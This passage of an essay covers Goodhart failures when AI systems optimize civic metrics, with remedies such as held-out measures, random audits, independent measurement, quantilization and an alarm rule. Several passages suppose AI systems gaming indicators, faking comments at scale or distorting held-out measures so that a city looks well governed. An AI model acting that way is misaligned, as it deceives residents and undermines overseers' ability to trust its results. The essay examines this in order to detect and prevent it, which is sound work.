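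Governments have nevertheless begun to use AI against flooding. Schmitz and colleagues recorded new AI tools in 21 of their 84 cases, for example to analyse comments on local plans in the UK and to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. AI could also speed up metric revision by looking for unusual patterns, testing proposed definitions on old data and recalculating earlier years. It would do less to shorten negotiations between countries, since governments would still want time to consider how a new definition affects them.

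Some responses are quick but create new problems for the metric. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation from some internet addresses. Fees are quick to introduce and usually reduce demand, but they deter poorer people most. If a city charged £10 for each complaint, complaints would fall and its services would look better without having improved. Redesigning a service avoids some of the unfairness of fees, but large redesigns can take years.

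Optimization has its own bottlenecks. An AI system can write a million messages in a day, but residents have no more time to read them. Many civic outcomes also change slowly, whoever is trying to improve them. If the city holds elections every four years, a system that learns only from turnout will get five results in 20 years, far too few for trial and error.

A city administration that wanted faster progress would probably have the system optimize something it can measure every day, such as clicks on voting reminders. The system could then run thousands of tests before the next election, but the city wouldn't find out until election day whether any of those clicks had led to votes.

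## Ways to keep indicators diagnostic

The city could find out sooner whether the clicks mean anything if it kept a second measure that the AI system has no access to. For instance, an outside firm could ask a random sample of residents every month when the election is and where they would vote. If clicks on the reminders doubled while the answers stayed the same, the city would have good reason, months before election day, to doubt that the reminders were working.

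### Held-out measures

A held-out measure can reveal a Goodhart failure, though it doesn't prevent one. When the city picked the best of 100 outreach plans, the winner scored about 3.55 on the metric but only 1.77 on the construct. A second measure with independent errors would give the winner 1.77 on average, because it wouldn't share the lucky errors that helped the plan win. The same check exposes gaming and extremal failures, as long as whatever inflated the first measure didn't affect the second. If the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second measure would average about 2.66, and half of the inflation would go undetected. The city should therefore choose a second measure that people would have to manipulate in a different way, rather than another web form with different questions.

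In Texas, for example, scores on the state's own school test rose so fast during the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' appraisals and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of pupils across the United States.

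Texas schools had little to gain from coaching pupils for the national test. It gives no results for individual pupils or schools, each pupil answers only some of the questions, and trained consultants run it. By contrast, teachers gave the state test to their own classes, and the state published the questions afterwards and asked similar ones the following year.

Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the national test rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils in Texas and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the rest of the country. On the state test, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. For comparison, pupils in small classes in Tennessee read about 0.25 standard deviations better than pupils in large ones. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on the national test, clearly more than pupils elsewhere. Part of the improvement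 in Texas therefore seems to have been real, though their gains on the state test were larger still.

The two tests even showed opposite trends in racial inequality. On the national test, the reading gap between white and Black fourth-graders was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than in 1994. On the state test, it had narrowed to about half that size. Some pupils answered nearly every question on the state test correctly, which would narrow the measured gap even if the difference in reading skill stayed the same. Klein and colleagues also thought it plausible that schools with many poor and minority pupils spent more time on narrow test practice, but they did not establish the cause.

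Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that pupils should be expected to improve more on a test that matches their state's curriculum than on a general one. This is a fair point, because a school that teaches the state's curriculum isn't gaming the test. The review also points out that another team at RAND, the research institute behind the Texas paper, had given Texas high marks using a different set of national tests and adjusting for pupils' backgrounds. Results from a held-out measure can therefore be disputed too. Schools could also influence the national test results to some extent. Texas excluded a growing share of pupils with disabilities, and more pupils dropped out or repeated a year, which may have raised its scores on the national test as well.

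Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others (correlations of 0.71 to 0.88). But a school's average on the state mathematics test was almost unrelated to its average on the outside mathematics test (correlation of 0.02). Education Next replies that 20 unrepresentative schools can't establish much, and Klein and colleagues were themselves reluctant to generalize from them, so the statewide comparison is stronger evidence.

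A later study by Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, followed Texas high-school pupils of the 1990s into college and work, where outcomes are much harder for a school to improve by coaching. The pass rate a school needed to avoid the lowest rating rose by five percentage points a year, from 25% in 1995 to 50% in 2000, so successive year groups in the same school faced different amounts of pressure. In year groups at risk of the lowest rating, pupils scored higher in mathematics, were more likely to finish a four-year degree, and earned about 1% more at age 25.

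Pressure to reach a higher rating had no such benefit. Test scores didn't rise, and the lowest-scoring pupils later had less education and lower earnings. Deming and colleagues found strong signs that schools had classified some of these pupils as needing special education, which removed them from the pass rate. The study compares degrees of pressure within one system, so it can't show whether Texas pupils would have been better off without any ratings. However, a target can inflate scores and still help some pupils. Officials can use the gap between a target and a held-out measure to determine how much of the gain to discount, but they need other evidence to judge whether the target did harm.

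Held-out measures also have drawbacks. The national test didn't run every year, and it gave no results for individual schools, so it could show that scores were inflated but not where. Data on earnings at 25 arrive about a decade too late to correct a school's methods. And if the city tried 20 AI systems and kept the one with the best survey results, the survey would no longer be held out, because the city would have used it to choose the system. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to train a model on a signal they also use to monitor it.

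### Random audits

Texas tried again to check its results in 1999, when the state's education agency gave a national test to a sample of pupils. The pupils scored slightly above the national average. But each participating school chose which classes and pupils took the test, and the agency didn't report how those pupils had done on the state test, so nobody could tell whether they were typical.

An auditor avoids this problem by choosing records at random, preferably after the people who keep them can no longer change them. The sample can be small. If 5% of the comments in a consultation are fake, carefully checking 60 comments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, whether the city received 10,000 comments or a million. If only one comment in 1,000 is fake, the auditor needs to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

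An AI that games an indicator at scale can be easier to catch than a person who does it once. If an auditor checks one record in 20, a person who files a single false comment has a 5% chance of being caught, while a program that files 100 has a chance of more than 99%. This assumes that the auditor can recognize a false comment and trace it to its source.

Audits mainly block the adversarial route, where someone invents or alters records, and do less against records that are accurate but uninformative. An auditor who only verified identities would approve every one-tap comment from a real person. A better audit would call a random sample of commenters and ask what the plan was about and what they wanted changed. This would take staff time, and a call from a city official might discourage people who criticized the city from writing again. For oversight metrics, planted errors serve a similar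 purpose by showing whether reviewers catch them.

### Several indicators at once

The city could track several indicators, so that a trick that raises one doesn't raise the others. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, notes that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and sport count for nothing. Adding even a rough measure of the missing subjects reduces the pressure to drop them. Using several indicators also reduces the effect of luck. When the error in a single metric varied as much as the construct, only half of a high score was real. Averaging four such metrics with independent errors would raise that share to four-fifths.

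In 1956, V. F. Ridgway was already sceptical that using several imperfect indicators would reduce the distortion caused by targeting one. According to Martin, a retired accounting professor who summarized Ridgway's paper, it describes cases in which single measures, multiple measures and composite scores each harmed an organization's overall performance. Campbell cites the paper with some unease, because he and many others had assumed that multiple indicators would help.

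Campbell's example of Soviet nail factories shows how adding targets could fail to prevent gaming. Factories made the largest nails when planners set targets by weight, and the smallest when planners counted items. Suppose builders need 1,000 nails of 10 grams each, so planners set targets of both 1,000 nails and 10 kilograms. A factory can meet both exactly with 900 one-gram tacks and 100 spikes of 91 grams each, without making a single nail the builders want. Adding a target rules out some ways of gaming, but a capable optimizer can search for one that satisfies all the targets.

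Extra indicators help least when the same trick works on all of them. Manheim's example is testing pupils in more subjects when the problem is cheating. In the city, a one-tap form could raise the numbers of comments, petition signatures and survey responses all at once. The city would get more protection by combining measures from different sources, such as a count of comments and a record of how often a comment changed a plan.

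Combining indicators into one score can also hide what the separate figures show. In an invented example, 70% of older residents and 40% of younger ones vote in the eastern half of a city, compared with 65% and 35% in the western half. Turnout is higher in the east for both age groups, but if older people make up 20% of the east and 80% of the west, total turnout is 46% in the east and 59% in the west. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and Manheim recommends keeping such figures separate so that people notice it. However, a long list of figures is harder to understand, and officials can choose whichever one looks best that year.

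### Secrecy, randomization and choosing afterwards

People can't easily game a metric they don't know. Manheim suggests that secrecy works best when people understand the goal but not how it will be measured, because that gives them a reason to pursue the goal itself. If they don't understand the goal either, the rewards will seem arbitrary. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because people can work out the metric from who gets rewarded.

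An AI system could learn secret weights especially quickly. If a score adds up five known components with fixed weights, five sufficiently different sets of results are enough to calculate the weights exactly. To keep them secret, the city would have to withhold the scores, which would give the system less to learn from. Manheim considers secret metrics more useful if people use them once and then change them, as examiners do with new questions every year. The Texas test had new questions every year, but they were so similar that practising old ones could still help.

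Randomization is an alternative to secrecy. The city might publish five measures and hold a lottery after the year ends to decide which one counts. Manheim argues that this makes gaming less rewarding, and a person who dislikes risk may well decide not to spend the year gaming a single measure. However, a system that maximizes its expected score would treat the lottery as an average of the five measures, since each has a one-in-five chance of counting. For such a system, the lottery's main advantage is that the city has to collect only one measure and can collect it well.

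Officials can also choose part of the metric after seeing how people behave, for example by dropping a measure that people have obviously gamed. Of the three methods, only this one can respond to a trick nobody predicted. Manheim warns that it also gives the people who choose the metric an opportunity for corruption, and recommends limiting it to parts of the metric and leaving the decision to someone not directly involved. The World Bank's business rankings show why these limits matter, since senior staff who changed a few data points late in the process could describe the changes as corrections.

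All three methods conflict with public accountability. If a government judges its AI system by a secret measure of democratic participation, citizens can't object that it measures the wrong thing and must trust officials not to replace it with a more flattering one. A secret measure of self-government would be particularly hard to defend, because citizens' ability to check on their rulers is part of what it should measure.

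The city can reduce the conflict by publishing the principles and keeping the details secret. It could announce what it wants to measure, who will measure it and how large the sample will be, but not which residents it will sample or in which weeks. It could also deposit the exact metric with a court or an outside auditor before the year begins and publish it afterwards, so that anyone could confirm officials hadn't changed it. For a lottery, the city could commit in advance to using the numbers from a public draw. Citizens would still wait a year to see the details, which seems acceptable for the timing of an audit but not for the definition of participation. They should be able to dispute that definition before the city acts on it.

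### Who measures

Texarkana discovered the contractors' test coaching because it had hired an outside evaluator. Campbell notes that in a later American experiment with paying contractors by results, the Seattle teachers' union acted as the watchdog. Although the union wasn't neutral, it had a reason to look for problems that the contractors would rather hide. Campbell wanted institutions to make such watchdog roles permanent.

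Official statistics depend on a similar separation. The United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics and Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics both expect statisticians to choose their methods on professional grounds, free from political interference. The British code also puts a senior statistician, rather than a minister, in charge of what to publish and when. Writing such rules does not ensure that they are followed, as China's local statistical bureaus showed. China's automatic air monitors may be the best evidence for taking measurement away from the people being evaluated, since reported pollution jumped as soon as readings stopped passing through local officials.

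Campbell also advised studying indicators that had resisted corruption, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. He thought the census had stayed uncorrupted largely because so little depended on it. That can't be true of the cost-of-living index, which he describes as a regular part of political decisions. He didn't explain why it had held up, but two things may have helped. Shoppers know roughly what things cost, so millions of people would notice a badly false figure. And people who gain from a high index, such as workers whose pay rises with prices, face employers and governments who gain from a low one, so each side has a reason to watch the other. If these opposing interests did help protect the index, letting an opposition party inspect the records behind a participation score might make the score safer.

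Organizations that use AI can apply the same principle internally. Niu proposes that the team that decides whether a system is safe to release should be independent of the team that optimizes its metrics. One of Niu's examples is a widely used health-risk algorithm that predicted patients' need for care from the cost of their care. It therefore gave sicker Black patients too low a priority, and this went largely unnoticed until outside researchers examined the system. Niu suggests judging a safety team's independence by looking for a documented record of releases it has delayed or blocked.

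Counting blocked releases would be a poor test of an evaluation team's independence, because the team could block a few harmless releases to look independent. An outsider would need to read the team's reasons for blocking them. Separating evaluation from development also takes time, since the people who know a system best are often those who built it, and an independent team has to learn what they know. Separation mostly prevents gaming by people who would otherwise evaluate their own work, so an honest, independent team can still measure the wrong thing.

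### Limits on optimization

The methods described so far detect inflated scores or make them harder to produce. Another approach limits how hard the system searches for a high score, which mainly reduces extremal failures. Manheim suggests using a metric as a minimum standard, for example by giving a bonus to every salesperson who reaches a set number of sales instead of only to the one who sells the most.

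In the earlier example of a content platform, total value peaked at 20, when revenue and engagement added up to 10. The system would have stopped at this peak if the designers had limited that sum to 10. A mistaken limit of 12 would still have given a total value of about 19.5, compared with 14.1 with no limit. A rough limit can therefore prevent most of the damage, but the designers would need some idea of where the peak was.

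Thresholds have their own problems, as the ambulance and blue-sky targets showed. Manheim cites a rule that limited how many hours airline crews could work. Once airlines had to record those hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, which may have left crews more overworked than before. In the Texas study by Deming and colleagues, both ratings were thresholds, but only the one that set a minimum standard helped pupils.

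*Early stopping* means ending optimization when a held-out measure stops improving, even if the target is still rising. Stopping halfway to the peak still gives three-quarters of the maximum gain on the curve that Gao and colleagues found for picking the best of many answers. If civic metrics behaved similarly, a city unsure where the peak was would lose little by stopping early.

*Quantilization* limits the search differently, by having a system pick at random from, say, the top-scoring 10% of the options that people would ordinarily choose. If one ordinary option in 1,000 would be disastrous, the chance of picking one is at most one in 100, even if every disastrous option scores in the top 10%. A system that always took the highest-scoring option might pick a disaster every time. Under the normal model used earlier, the average plan in the top 10% has a true value of 1.24, compared with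 1.77 for the best of 100, so quantilization gives up about 30% of the gain in exchange for safety.

Quantilization's guarantee depends on the original set of options. If an AI system generates the options too, nobody knows whether only one in 1,000 is disastrous. The risk also accumulates, so a city that made 100 such decisions, each with a 1% risk, would have a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Neither quantilization nor Marklund and colleagues' result on limited optimization shows a city how much restraint is enough.

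### An alarm rule

A held-out measure is only useful if someone has decided in advance when to act on it. Suppose the city's participation score is the percentage of residents recorded as taking part in a local decision that year, and its AI system raises the score from 49% to 61%. An independent firm surveys 1,000 residents before the system starts and another 1,000 a year later, and the share who say they took part in a local decision rises from 49% to 51%.

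The margin of error for the change between the two surveys is

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51/1000 + 0.51 × 0.49/1000) ≈ 4.4 percentage points.

The survey is consistent with anything from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 6.4. The score rose by 12 points, 10 more than the survey, and sampling error is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. A rule could require an investigation whenever the gap is wider than the margin.

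While it investigates, the city should stop rewarding anyone for the score and stop the AI system from introducing new methods. An auditor could then call a random sample of the newly recorded participants and check which outreach method brought them in. The city should keep publishing the score, with a note about the discrepancy, because withdrawing it would hide the problem from residents.

The alarm doesn't prove gaming. Residents may have forgotten a short form they filled in months ago, or may not think of it as taking part. The score may count some people twice or include people who have moved away. The survey could also be flawed. If the system had translated its notices and brought in residents who spoke little English, a survey in English would miss the improvement. An investigator who assumed the survey was right might then stop the most useful thing the system had done.

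A city that applied the rule to 20 indicators would also expect about one false alarm every two years from chance alone. Missed failures may be a bigger problem. If the score grows three points faster than the survey each year, a comparison with the previous year will usually miss the difference, but a comparison with the first survey should reveal a gap of about six points after two years. Detecting a two-point gap in a single year would require about 4,800 people in each survey, which might cost more than the city wants to spend.

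### Whether every use creates a target

A more basic objection to all of these methods is that an indicator is useful only if it affects decisions, and once it does, somebody has a reason to influence it. InformIT's *The Intended Uses of Performance Measurement in Organizations* distinguishes measurements meant to change people's behaviour from those valued mainly for information. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, Ridgway doubted that this distinction would hold in practice, arguing that people are likely to treat even a purely informational measure as a definition of what matters in their job.

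Manheim describes a British case that supports Ridgway. A reading check for children in their first years at school could identify those at risk of falling behind. Officials soon also used it to judge teachers and schools, although it added little to existing assessments of the children. The way a diagnostic measure is calculated cannot prevent a later government from attaching rewards to it.

The degree to which an indicator is a target depends on how much people can gain from the number, who sees it, and how long it takes to arrive. National test results influenced arguments about education policy in Texas, but no principal could expect a promotion for raising the state's average. Pupils' earnings at 25 matter a great deal to policy, but by the time they are known, many of their school's staff will have left.

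A variation on the earlier effort model makes the effect of the stakes clearer. Suppose an official values each unit of real improvement at 1 for its own sake and also gains s for every point on the metric. As before, each activity gets harder the more the official does of it, but total effort is no longer fixed. The official then chooses 1 + s units of real improvement and s/c units of gaming, where c measures how hard gaming is.

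| Stakes (s) | Price of gaming (c) | Real improvement | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 100 |

When gaming an indicator takes as much effort as improving the service it measures, low stakes almost eliminate gaming. This supports keeping stakes low, although officials also improve the service less. But if AI reduces the effort of gaming a hundredfold, low stakes produce as much gaming as high stakes used to. An indicator that was reliable for decades could then become a target even if nobody increases the reward attached to it.

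An AI system may distort an indicator even if it isn't rewarded for that particular number. If an administration asks it to make the city look well governed, it could try to influence every indicator that journalists or voters read, including those held out from its targets. In that case, keeping an indicator diagnostic requires restricting what the system can see and affect, as well as keeping the stakes low.

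No useful indicator is completely free from pressure, but some are more corrupted than others. It therefore makes sense to keep measuring the pressure, for example by comparing indicators with different stakes. Officials can also use indicators in ways that give people less reason to hide bad results. Manheim, for example, suggests using a measure to identify people who are struggling and pair them with people who are doing well, instead of using it to decide bonuses.

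### Matching methods to metrics

The most useful version of each method depends on what the city can check independently. The city can verify whether a person sent a comment or whether a reviewer missed an error, but it has no correct level of trust to compare survey results with. It should therefore set targets for the reliability of its offices, but not for trust.

| Method | Participation | Trust | Oversight of AI decisions |
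|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out measure | Household survey on whether residents took part and what they wanted | Survey by an independent organization, compared with audited error rates | Experts decide a random sample of signed cases again |
| Random audit | Calls to a random sample of commenters or signatories | Checks that respondents are real and belong to the sample | A second officer reads the full file |
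| Several indicators | Turnout and comments by age and district, plus changes made to plans | Separate questions about each office | Errors caught, sound decisions rejected and corrections that took effect |
| Secrecy or randomization | Public definition, secret audit sample | Public questions, random survey dates | Secret planted errors, published after the test |
| Independent measurement | Electoral or statistical office keeps the records | Statistical office controls the questions and publication | Auditor reports to someone outside the office |
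| Limits on optimization | AI system chooses only among formats that staff already use | No target for the trust score | Minimum detection rate, with a limit on sound decisions rejected |
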